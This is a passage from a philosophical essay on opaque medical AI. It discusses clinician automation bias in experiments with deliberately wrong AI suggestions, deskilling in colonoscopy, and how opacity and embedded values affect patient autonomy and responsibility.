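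Durán and Jongsma give a more general account of why people may trust a black box. They call it computational reliabilism. Its central claim is that a result deserves trust if it comes from a process that usually produces trustworthy results, even if nobody can follow the process. They imagine a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Its users need some way to tell reliability from a lucky run, and there are four main indicators:

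- Developers have checked the system's results against known solutions and experimental data.
- They have tested whether the results reflect something real or an artefact of the model.
- The methods behind it have a record of success or failure elsewhere.
- Experts have examined and endorsed it.

Durán and Jongsma see some value in explanations, since they would add transparency as a further indicator of reliability. They also accept that reliability varies between institutions, and give the example of Watson for Oncology in New York and Copenhagen. The first sepsis model shows why this matters, since its installation in hundreds of hospitals was not evidence that it worked.

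They also argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable system detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would think it safer to wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the prediction, but it isn't enough to decide which risk to take. Lang (2021), in *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, welcomes the emphasis on reliability but agrees that blind deference would be irresponsible.

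In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman finds the case against black boxes compelling when they work autonomously, but does not think it extends to every medical tool that lacks an explanation. This seems right, at least where a clinician can check the output against other evidence.

### Errors that no doctor would make

Herrmann and colleagues doubt that a clinician can use such evidence rationally when it conflicts with the verdict of a more accurate black box. If two doctors disagree about a skin lesion, each can point to features of the lesion, which philosophers call first-order evidence, and one may persuade the other. With a black box, the doctor has only its verdict and track record. These are higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that some good evidence exists, so the doctor has no reasoning about the lesion to examine or dispute.

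A doctor might follow whichever has the better record, herself or the system. Herrmann and colleagues suppose that the system is right in 95% of cases and the doctor in 85%. They object that the two make different mistakes, so the system will sometimes be wrong when she is right. For example, Lang and colleagues report that Google's mammogram system did better than US radiologists on average, yet missed some cancers that all six radiologists found.

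The doctor also knows when her own average is a poor guide, for example because she is tired, the image is blurred or the case is a textbook one. She knows much less about which cases the system is likely to get wrong. Herrmann and colleagues describe an image classifier that identified a dragonfly as a manhole cover with 99% probability. A person would have found the picture easy and could not have told from it that the classifier would fail. In a hospital, a different camera or contrast agent might cause a similar error, perhaps through a change too slight to see.

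In some experiments, people have predicted which pictures a machine would get wrong. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to medicine. The pictures varied widely, and the participants already knew what was in them, whereas a doctor consults the system because she is unsure. They conclude that her disagreement with the system is "rationally irresolvable".

That conclusion seems too strong, because a record of past disagreements would help her. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time and the doctor 85%, they err independently, and they have only two diagnoses to choose from. They will disagree in 18.5% of cases, with the system right in 14.25% of all cases (0.95 × 0.15) and the doctor in 4.25% (0.05 × 0.85). The system is therefore right in about 77% of their disagreements, well below its usual 95%. If she is right in 99% of textbook cases and the system is still right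 in 95%, she is right in about 84% of their disagreements over those cases and should usually trust herself. The system's strange errors make her opinion more valuable here because they occur in cases she finds easy.

Herrmann and colleagues stress that the doctor does not know how accurate the system is in her textbook cases. But a hospital could find out by asking doctors to record their diagnosis and confidence before they see the output, and then following up the patients. She would not learn from the resulting statistic why the system was wrong, but she could use it to decide rationally how much weight to give the system's output.

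Even if the radiologist should have believed the system's report, he may still have had good reason to recommend a biopsy. Suppose half the tumours seen at his hospital are malignant, and he and the system have the accuracies given above for both malignant and benign tumours. When he suspects cancer and the system reports a benign tumour, the chance of cancer is about 23%. The system is probably right, but few doctors would rule out a biopsy at those odds. If only one tumour in ten is malignant, the chance falls to about 3%, and the decision is harder. If the hospital had calculated these chances, it could have told him when to recommend a biopsy despite the system's report.

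Lang and colleagues doubt that consulting a second doctor whenever the first disagrees with the system will remain useful as systems improve, since the second doctor may share the first one's biases. Arithmetic partly supports their doubt. If the system were right 99% of the time and the doctor still 85%, the system would be right in about 95% of their disagreements. Checking would eventually do more harm than good, but a hospital would need to keep measuring accuracy to know when.

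Herrmann and colleagues do not conclude that every system must provide explanations. They give the example of software that recommends a stitching pattern to a surgeon repairing a heart valve. The surgeon has only minutes and could do little with an explanation, and the patient is unconscious. They suggest limiting the doctor's responsibility for catching errors in such cases, and elsewhere mention placing it with manufacturers and health institutions. Manufacturers and hospitals can reasonably take on much of it because they can test the software before the operation and keep checking its results afterwards, while the surgeon sees one recommendation at a time.

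## Whether a clinician's final decision amounts to control

If makers cannot tell which patients their system will get wrong, somebody else has to catch the errors, usually the clinician. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* describes a consensus that AI should support human decisions about individual patients but never replace them. Many people who deny that there is a responsibility gap also assume that a doctor who can overrule the software controls what happens.

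A clinician has guidance control only if she would usually overrule the software when she had good reason to. A clinician who would accept any output has the same formal authority as one who checks it, but she does not protect the patient from the software's errors. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

### Radiologists and planted errors

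Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, part of a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The Radiological Society of North America's press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), gives the size of each group.

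| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger. According to Sánchez's review of this research, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems that hospitals use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI. Part of the difference between the last two columns may therefore come from right suggestions helping the radiologists rather than wrong ones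 misleading them.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a University of Nottingham team has since made that comparison. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The set contained unusually many of the tool's errors, including 14 cancers it had missed. The readers typically caught 71% of those cancers without the tool and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less with the tool.

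The readers handled false alarms much better. On 14 normal mammograms where the tool had marked something, they correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. A mark shows the reader where to look, and she can then judge that spot. When the tool misses a cancer, she has no mark to judge and may be reassured by its absence. A clinician's final say therefore seems to protect patients better from false alarms than from missed disease, which is usually the more dangerous error.

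*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* gives more hopeful evidence about the effect of experience. Nine readers examined the same brain scans with and without AI. The AI's false alarms strongly affected inexperienced readers. They rated scans with false alarms as unremarkable 19 out of 30 times without AI, but only 7 out of 30 times with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 out of 30 times in both conditions. Thirty ratings are too few to show that experts are immune, but they suggest that some clinicians can ignore a wrong prompt.

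Clinicians may also judge a case correctly and still defer to a wrong AI estimate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with trainees in breast imaging. In 19.4% of the cases they had placed in the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI estimate, they changed their plan for the patient to fit the estimate. The deferential radiologist did something similar, though he had a good reason because the system had a better record.

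Doctors also defer to human experts in this way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. But a flaw in an AI system can mislead more doctors than a human expert's blind spot, because the same software may advise doctors in hundreds of hospitals, while the expert advises only the colleagues who ask.

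### Doctors and language models

A radiologist can at least check a system's advice by looking at the image again. A language model often gives a finished diagnosis with reasons, and checking it can take almost as much thought as reaching a diagnosis without it. The clinician then faces the choice Habli and colleagues described, between redoing the system's work and following it blindly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of them got the model's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six. Diagnostic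 reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group with the real recommendations and 73.3% in the group with the errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

The average understates the harm the errors did, because half of the second group's cases contained no errors. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the whole difference came from the other three, where it would have been about 28 points (14 × 6 ÷ 3). Sánchez adds that the trial had no untrained group, so it shows that the training was not enough but not whether it helped.

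*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with a similar design, in which researchers tried to help doctors see when to be suspicious of the model's advice. The 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light that showed how reliable the recommendation was. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

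The traffic light shows the doctor where the system is likely to be wrong, which is information that Herrmann and colleagues thought she lacked. However, the light was based on the combined ratings of three other language models. If all three make the same mistake as the first model, the light will be green for a wrong answer, and a doctor who trusts it will have deferred to language models on both the answer and whether to trust it.

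Researchers at Columbia University found that people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, this was true even of physicians, and the effect was particularly strong when the model's explanation came first.

All of these were exercises. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but it is little evidence of what they would do with a wrong recommendation.

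### When clinicians do better with AI

Most advice from a good system is right, so clinicians who tend to follow it may still do better overall. The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez summarises. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and had 44% less reading to do. Their rate of false alarms was no higher. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common, which suggests that readers with AI support were not missing more of the dangerous ones.

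This is compatible with the Nottingham result. A tool can help readers find many cancers they would have missed and also make them less alert to the few it misses. Women as a group are then better off, although a particular woman may die of a cancer an unaided reader would have seen.

*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, where an AI device helped endoscopists at every skill level find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. But *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* found that support from language models raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60% to about 85% among non-specialists, while expert specialists showed no clear gain. The clinicians who benefit most from good advice thus seem to be largely the same people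 who are most misled by bad advice.

Trials of language models have also compared the doctors with the model working alone. The first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4 with 50 doctors in the United States. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan completed by 58 doctors who had been trained to use language models. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with theirs and discussed the differences.

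| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| The trial in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above doctors who used it |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% if the model went first, 82% if the doctor did | 87% |

Doctors with the model did better than doctors without it in two of the three trials, but they did not beat the model alone in any of them. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* notes the same pattern in an earlier trial on managing patients' treatment. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models have probably widened the gap. Medical Economics cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 specialists in internal medicine did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases.

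Some arithmetic shows why it is hard for a doctor with a final say to improve on a good system. In the earlier example, where the system is right 95% of the time and the doctor 85%, she alone is right in 4.25% of cases and the system alone in 14.25%. Suppose she overrules the system in a share *h* of the first kind of case and a share *f* of the second. Then:

accuracy of the pair = 95% + (4.25% × *h*) − (14.25% × *f*)

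To improve on the system, the clinician has to be more than three times as likely to overrule it when she is right as when she is wrong. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements where she is right and 10% of those where she is wrong, their joint decision is right 95.7% of the time. If she overrules it in 20% of those where she is wrong, the figure falls to 94.3%, and her patients would have been slightly better off if the system had decided alone.

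*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* argues that doctors have freedom of judgement only because it serves patients, so limiting it is justifiable if something else serves them better. AI may eventually do so in some diagnostic tasks, though treatment also depends on what the patient wants.

The formula also shows that a doctor can be accurate without having any control over the result, since one who always accepts the output is right 95% of the time. Everett and colleagues found that clinicians who saw the model's opinion first made better decisions about the final diagnosis and next steps than those who gave their own opinion first. If seeing it first made them more deferential, as the Columbia research suggests, their deference may have helped them, because the model was usually right. A high combined score for clinician and model is therefore no evidence that the clinician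 is checking the model's output.

A second opinion from a machine is also not always independent. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case itself before considering the doctor's answer. Yet when the doctor went first, the model's list included all three of her initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Such agreement may therefore reassure a doctor even when the model is only repeating her opinion.

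### Whether the skill to overrule lasts

A doctor can sensibly overrule a system only if she could have done the task reasonably well without it. If using the system weakens that skill, a final say that gives her real control now may give her less in five years.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it for routine use and in the three months after. According to Sánchez, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, such as age and sex.

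This comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall. Once the centres had AI, staff may have tended to use it for the patients who seemed most likely to have adenomas. That would have left fewer adenomas to find in the remaining patients, even if nobody's skill had changed. The detection rate might also have been falling already, or it might vary with the season. Observing a group of endoscopists who never used AI over the same months would have helped to rule this out. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. According to HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure "might reduce" unassisted detection.

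Even if AI did cause it, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but paid less attention when the AI was off because they had got used to its help. Inattention would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but patients would be no safer in the meantime.

Follow-up work has so far been reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

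| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, the inexperienced group did about as well at the end as at the beginning, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the tool. The experienced group's performance hardly changed.

The result does not refute the Polish one. The phases came in a fixed order, so changes over time could be mistaken for an effect of AI, as in the Polish study. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes anything from a fall to roughly 23% to a rise to roughly 31%, so a decline almost as large as the Polish one remains possible. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend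 on AI, because it did not help them in the first place.

A three-year study at a single Japanese hospital, with AI in half of the endoscopy rooms, also found no sign of deskilling. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". Training with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later scored better on measures of quality, though the study included only six endoscopists.

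All of this concerns colonoscopy, in which the endoscopist still guides the instrument and watches the screen throughout. Someone who reads only the scans that software has flagged gets much less practice, and we can infer little from colonoscopy about what would happen to her skill.

### What clinicians say about their own autonomy

Clinicians themselves do not seem very worried. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven hospital doctors in Germany who had used an AI system that recommends antibiotics for sepsis. Most did not expect to lose clinical autonomy, and one was "not worried" about it. All seven thought that AI should not replace doctors as decision-makers. But some expected deskilling or automation bias, and a few said they would doubt their own competence if an AI system disagreed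 with them.

The interviews took place in 2024, lasted 21 minutes on average and served mainly to test the questions for a larger study. Seven people are too few to represent a profession, but their answers show how someone can expect to keep her authority and to use it less.

*The “Magical Theory” of AI in Medicine* (Lorenzini, Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues, 2024) reports more concern about deference. The study analysed 30 of 41 interviews with people who worked with medical AI, and some participants discussed the risk of "losing" decisional power by relying on AI too much. Only nine of the 30 had a medical background, and the interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT.

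Patients also depend on the clinician having the final say. Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, surveyed the German public in 2023 about software for emergency doctors who advise ambulance crews remotely. They told respondents that the doctor would still make every decision. The 497 people whose answers they analysed were moderately in favour, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 4. One respondent expected fewer errors because of the "four-eyes principle", by which two people check the same thing, but this works only if the second checks independently.

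These reports and the experiments do not strictly contradict each other. A doctor who says she has kept her autonomy may mean that nobody has taken away her right to decide, which is true. The experiments measure whether she would decide differently if the advice were wrong. That is hard for her to know, because an error she has accepted looks correct to her. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, more than 95% of the clinicians said the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Among those who gave their own answer first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model, but fell in 12. Grosser and colleagues did not test how their seven doctors responded to wrong advice, so nobody knows whether those doctors judged themselves correctly.

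### When a final say is real control

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* argues that a doctor using AI needs three things to decide autonomously: enough information about the system and its output, the competence to fit that output into her own judgement, and the freedom to depart from it when she has good reason. The experiments suggest that she also needs time and a chance to think first.

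Checking a model's opinion takes longer than agreeing with it. Everett and colleagues found that clinicians who formed their own opinion first took about 90 seconds more per case than those who saw the model's opinion first, after excluding participants who did not follow the instructions. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that doctors in the trial about managing treatment scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 but took about two minutes longer per case. A hospital that buys software to see more patients per hour may be taking away the time doctors need to disagree with it.

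Making a diagnosis before seeing the software's output is worth the time when an error would be serious, even if it does not raise the average score. A doctor who has written down her own diagnosis can compare the two. This will not help with a cancer that neither she nor the software notices, but it could reduce the harm the Nottingham team measured, where readers missed cancers they had been able to find alone.

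A clinician probably needs regular work without the system to keep her skill. Sánchez proposes that hospitals audit how well clinicians perform unaided and track how often they disagree with the software and overrule it. An override rate near zero should worry a hospital unless the system hardly ever errs. A high rate is not reassuring either if most of the overrides are mistakes.

Clinicians' freedom to disagree with an AI system depends on what happens to them when they do. One of the German doctors expected health insurers to argue for "listening to AI", and others thought savings from AI could lead to pressure over costs. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggests that clinicians show less automation bias when they feel accountable for their own decisions. But accountability could backfire if only those who overrule the system have to explain themselves, an arrangement that Omeljančiuk and colleagues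 warned against.

The deferential radiologist had real control over his decision, unlike his colleague who clicks "agree" without looking. Their patients' files look the same, but a hospital could tell the two doctors apart by occasionally adding old scans with known diagnoses and incorrect AI outputs to the ordinary queue. It would have to do this without identifying the test scans, since a doctor who knows she is being tested may look harder than usual.

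## Whether opaque AI undermines autonomy, and whether responsibility goes with it

A clinician with the final say can decide what to do with an output she cannot explain, but her patient often hears only the result. Matthias wrote about the people who make and operate machines, but patients also have plans that depend on the software's output. Some philosophers think opacity takes away part of patients' ability to govern their own lives, and with it part of their responsibility.

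### Not knowing what would change the result

People plan around the decisions that others will make about them. They study for the degree an employer wants, or drive carefully to keep their insurance cheap. Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that opaque systems interfere with such planning because people cannot see what affects the systems' decisions.

Vaassen imagines GOV-1, a program that uses a questionnaire to select all government employees. No committee or rival program would choose better, and rejected applicants can ask for a second review. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to work for high grades or apply for an exchange programme, or how much time with friends to give up. A system can therefore be accurate, fair and open to appeal and still reduce people's autonomy.

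Vaassen defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp what causes its results and how changing those causes would change the results. This covers more than black boxes. A hospital that keeps a simple formula secret makes it opaque to patients, even though the formula's makers can read all of it.

Suppose a woman with severe arthritis asks for a hip replacement. The hospital has too few surgeons, so it uses software to predict how well each patient would recover and operates only on those who score at least 60. She scores 52, and nobody can tell her why. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, name both health care and the allocation of scarce resources among the areas where opacity is especially serious, and her case belongs to both. Vaassen's argument would apply to her as follows:

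1. To govern her life, she must be able to pursue her important goals effectively, and for that she needs to know roughly what affects whether she reaches them.
2. An opaque system hides what affects its decisions.
3. So the software makes her less autonomous with respect to the operation.
4. She is responsible for an outcome only to the extent that what she intends is reliably connected with what happens.
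5. If she does not know how to affect the outcome, that connection is weaker.
6. So the software also makes her less responsible for whether she gets the operation.

The first half is convincing if she could have done something about her score. She might be able to stop smoking or lose weight, and if she knew how much each would help, she could decide whether it was worth the effort. If the score depends on her age and an old fracture, she can do nothing to raise it. An explanation would still help her plan, since she could stop waiting and look for another hospital, but she loses less without one.

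The argument is much weaker for diagnosis. The patient whose radiologist deferred to the AI could not have changed how the tumour looked on the X-ray, no matter how well anyone explained the software.

The second half concerns the woman's own responsibility. It implies that the hospital cannot fairly tell her she should have stopped smoking if nobody had told her that smoking counted. It does not excuse the hospital, because the managers chose the software and set the threshold at 60 when they could have set it at 50. To excuse them or the clinicians, someone would have to show that they also lacked influence over what happened to her, and her lack of influence is not evidence that they did.

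### Explaining a score without opening the black box

Vaassen thinks the woman needs to know which changes in her circumstances would reliably change the result, but doesn't need to follow the software's calculations. A list of the parts of the network that her application activated would be accurate but useless to her. The hospital can look for the relevant changes by altering the inputs, as LIME does.

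Suppose her score rises by 6 points if the hospital changes her record from smoker to non-smoker, and by 3 if it lowers her recorded weight by five kilos. Both changes together might take her to 52 + 6 + 3 = 61, just over the threshold. The hospital would have to test them together to be sure, because the combined effect of two changes in a neural network is not always the sum of their separate effects.

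Such a test shows how to raise the score, but raising the score may not improve recovery. Perhaps smokers in the training data recovered badly because they were poorer and had less help at home. Quitting smoking would then get her the operation without making it more likely to succeed. Vaassen accepts that explanations of this kind can present a correlation as a cause, but points out that every explanation leaves out details and so may leave out important ones.

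Vaassen also discusses a complaint by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who favours models that people can understand. Many explanation methods report the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, but people differ in what they find easy. Getting a better-paid job may be easier than moving house for one person but harder for another. The woman may be able to stop smoking but not to attend three physiotherapy sessions a week, because she looks after her husband. The hospital should therefore tell her about several ways to reach 60.

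Publishing the criteria has drawbacks. Patients who can pay for a personal trainer would benefit most. People may also meet a criterion without having the quality it was supposed to indicate, as students might join a debating club only because GOV-1 rewards it. Vaassen grants that such drawbacks can sometimes outweigh the gain in autonomy. The second drawback seems less worrying in medicine, because a patient who stops smoking only to raise her score has still stopped smoking, though she could also lie about having stopped.

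If the hospital did this work, its software could remain a black box to engineers without reducing the woman's autonomy much. So the harm Vaassen describes depends at least as much on what hospitals are willing to find out and tell patients as on the kind of model they buy.

### Constrained but still answerable

Vaassen treats responsibility as falling when autonomy falls. In *The misguided marriage of responsibility and autonomy*, Oshana (2002) argues that philosophers link the two by mistake, because they confuse being an autonomous person, which is a fact about someone's life as a whole, with acting autonomously in a single decision. Only acting autonomously seems closely tied to responsibility for an act, and a person can do that without being an autonomous person.

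Oshana also thinks that autonomy and responsibility require different kinds of rationality. *Autonomy and Responsibility* (Radoilska, 2022) explains her argument that an autonomous person must be able to keep her plans consistent, find the means to carry them out and revise them when necessary. A responsible person must be able to recognise moral considerations as reasons to act. She can still be responsible if she ignores them, as long as she could have understood that ignoring them was wrong. Autonomy also requires control over the course of one's life, whereas responsibility requires only guidance control over the particular action.

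Oshana gives the example of a submissive person who is not autonomous because he lets others run his life. But unless his own psychology or the people he follows have left him unable to take part in social life, he remains "a competent subject of moral address", and someone he has hurt can fairly ask him to explain himself.

Other philosophers separate autonomy from moral responsibility in different ways. John Martin Fischer, in a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), holds that autonomy requires moral responsibility but also "listening to one's own voice", so a person can be responsible without being autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) suggests that a person might also be autonomous without being responsible, because she might govern herself but be unable to tell right from wrong, and so not be to blame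 for doing wrong.

Nomy Arpaly uses the example of Huckleberry Finn, who believes he should turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but cannot do it. He has lost control of himself, yet he deserves praise because he is responding to good moral reasons without realising it. In *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, Arpaly warns that philosophers often move too quickly from the importance of autonomy to claims about responsibility.

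Radoilska replies that "autonomy" and "responsibility" each have several senses, and that the two can be separated only in some of these senses. If autonomy means self-governance and responsibility means having to account for what one does, both come from the same capacity to act for one's own reasons. They look different because people usually ask whether someone is autonomous over a whole life, but whether they are responsible for a single act.

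This makes Oshana's disagreement with Vaassen smaller than it first appears, because Vaassen discusses autonomy over a particular outcome, which is close to the kind Oshana links with responsibility. Oshana's argument counts more strongly against anyone who treats a general loss of self-government, such as Ellul and Winner described, as an excuse for a particular act. Even if technology has gradually taken over a doctor's working life, she may still have to answer for what she did to a particular patient.

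NarxCare, which predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted, puts some American doctors in this position. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, report that the tool screens a patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers, and may lose their licences and even face prosecution.

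Imagine that a man in severe pain has a suspicious score because of his dog's painkillers. He explains this to his doctor, who believes him but refuses to prescribe the drug because she wants to protect her licence. She has little autonomy in this part of her work. But she understands why he needs the drug and has the authority to prescribe it, so by Oshana's standard she has to answer to him. The threat to her career may make her less blameworthy, as threats often do. The people who decided to judge doctors by the score should share the blame for her refusal.

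Now suppose that the man never mentions the dog and the doctor does not know that the score includes veterinary prescriptions. She has a better excuse, because she lacked a fact she needed for this decision, though the excuse may fail if she should have found out how the score works. Her overall autonomy is the same in both versions, and the difference in blame comes from what she knew. For clinicians, then, the ordinary conditions of control and knowledge seem to settle most of the question of responsibility, and asking whether they were also autonomous adds little.

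### Losing a skill and losing control over values

Some losses of autonomy hardly matter. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a programmer who can no longer write certain code alone but writes better code with an AI assistant. The programmer depends on the tool for one task but is better able to achieve the larger goal. Similarly, a doctor who relies on a calculator and can no longer work out a dose by hand has probably lost little, as long as the calculator is reliable and always available.

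Buijsman and colleagues worry much more that people will lose their skill at making decisions, including the ability to tell when to doubt the software, and that they will lose control over their values. They regard a change in someone's values as her own only if she could notice it and judge whether it fits her deepest commitments. A doctor might start out wanting her patients to live as they choose and, after years of working with software that ranks treatments by survival, come to see the longest survival as the best result. If she could not have noticed the change, she never had the chance to reject it.

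They think such a loss is harder to repair than the loss of a skill. People can often notice that they have become worse at something, and practice or removing the software may restore the skill. But someone whose values have changed will use the new values to judge whether anything is wrong. Winner's reverse adaptation works the same way, but Buijsman and colleagues can draw on experiments as well as examples.

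In a study by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote short posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that favoured one side. They tended to argue for the model's side, and to lean towards it when they gave their own opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the model's bias when it matched their existing view, and only 30% when it contradicted that view. In a study by Vicente and Matute, people classified medical images with help from a biased AI system, and kept making the system's errors in a second task without its help.

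These results show that an AI system can influence people without their noticing and that the influence can persist after they stop using it. They do not show that it changes anyone's deeper values, because an opinion about social media is not a central commitment for most people and a mistake about an image is not a value. Vicente and Matute also tested people on only one task after removing the system. Buijsman and colleagues hypothesize that such changes build up gradually, but nobody has yet followed doctors for long enough to test this.

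If the hypothesis is right, it would not excuse the doctor in most cases. When a patient tells her he would prefer a shorter life at home, she can still understand him and act on his wish. She would have an excuse only if the software had left her unable to see his wish as a reason to act, which would be a far greater change than any of these experiments found.

Hospitals could provide some of the protection through how they organise the work. Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people tasks of their own instead of making them correct the software. In a breast-screening trial they describe, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan separately, so the radiologist kept practising the whole skill, and women went for further tests if either reader flagged something. The arrangement improved detection, and it saved work because the usual practice takes two radiologists. There is no equally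 simple way to protect values, but a doctor could ask her patient what he wants from treatment, and write it down, before either of them sees a recommendation.

### Rankings with values built in

In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) uses Watson for Oncology to argue that the values built into software can undermine a patient's choices even if the doctor's own values never change. Watson sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by disease-free survival, the time that patients live without signs of the cancer. McDougall describes this as a choice to maximise lifespan, which the makers had made for every patient and which the list did not openly state. She fears a return to the days when doctors decided what was best for patients, but with the computer now deciding.

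Some invented figures show how much the choice can matter. Treatment A gives patients 30 months on average, 12 of them with severe side effects. Treatment B gives 24 months, with 2 such months. A ranking by survival puts A first. But suppose a patient thinks a month with severe side effects is worth only a fraction *w* of a good one. For her, the treatments are worth:

A = 18 + 12*w*

B = 22 + 2*w*

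They are equal when *w* is 0.4. A patient who values a bad month at less than 40% of a good one should choose B, and the ranking is wrong for her even if every prediction behind it is correct.

McDougall considers the reply that patients can bring in their own values once they have seen the ranked list. Watson also gave doctors information about side effects to discuss with patients. McDougall answers that patients' values should determine the ranking from the start, not just their reaction to a ranking somebody else has chosen. She wants "value-flexible" software, which would record what matters to each patient and rank the treatments accordingly. This could improve on present practice, because doctors often fail to ask patients about their values.

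Ezio Di Nucci objects in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that McDougall fails to distinguish advice from decisions, since Watson advised and doctors and patients could still decide. He is right about who had the authority to decide, but the research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that people treat advice from software as merely one opinion. For example, a patient who sees treatment A in green at the top of the list may never ask about treatment B. Di Nucci also thinks McDougall overlooks how far machine learning could help doctors fit treatment to the individual, but this is compatible with her proposal, since she wants the software to do that.

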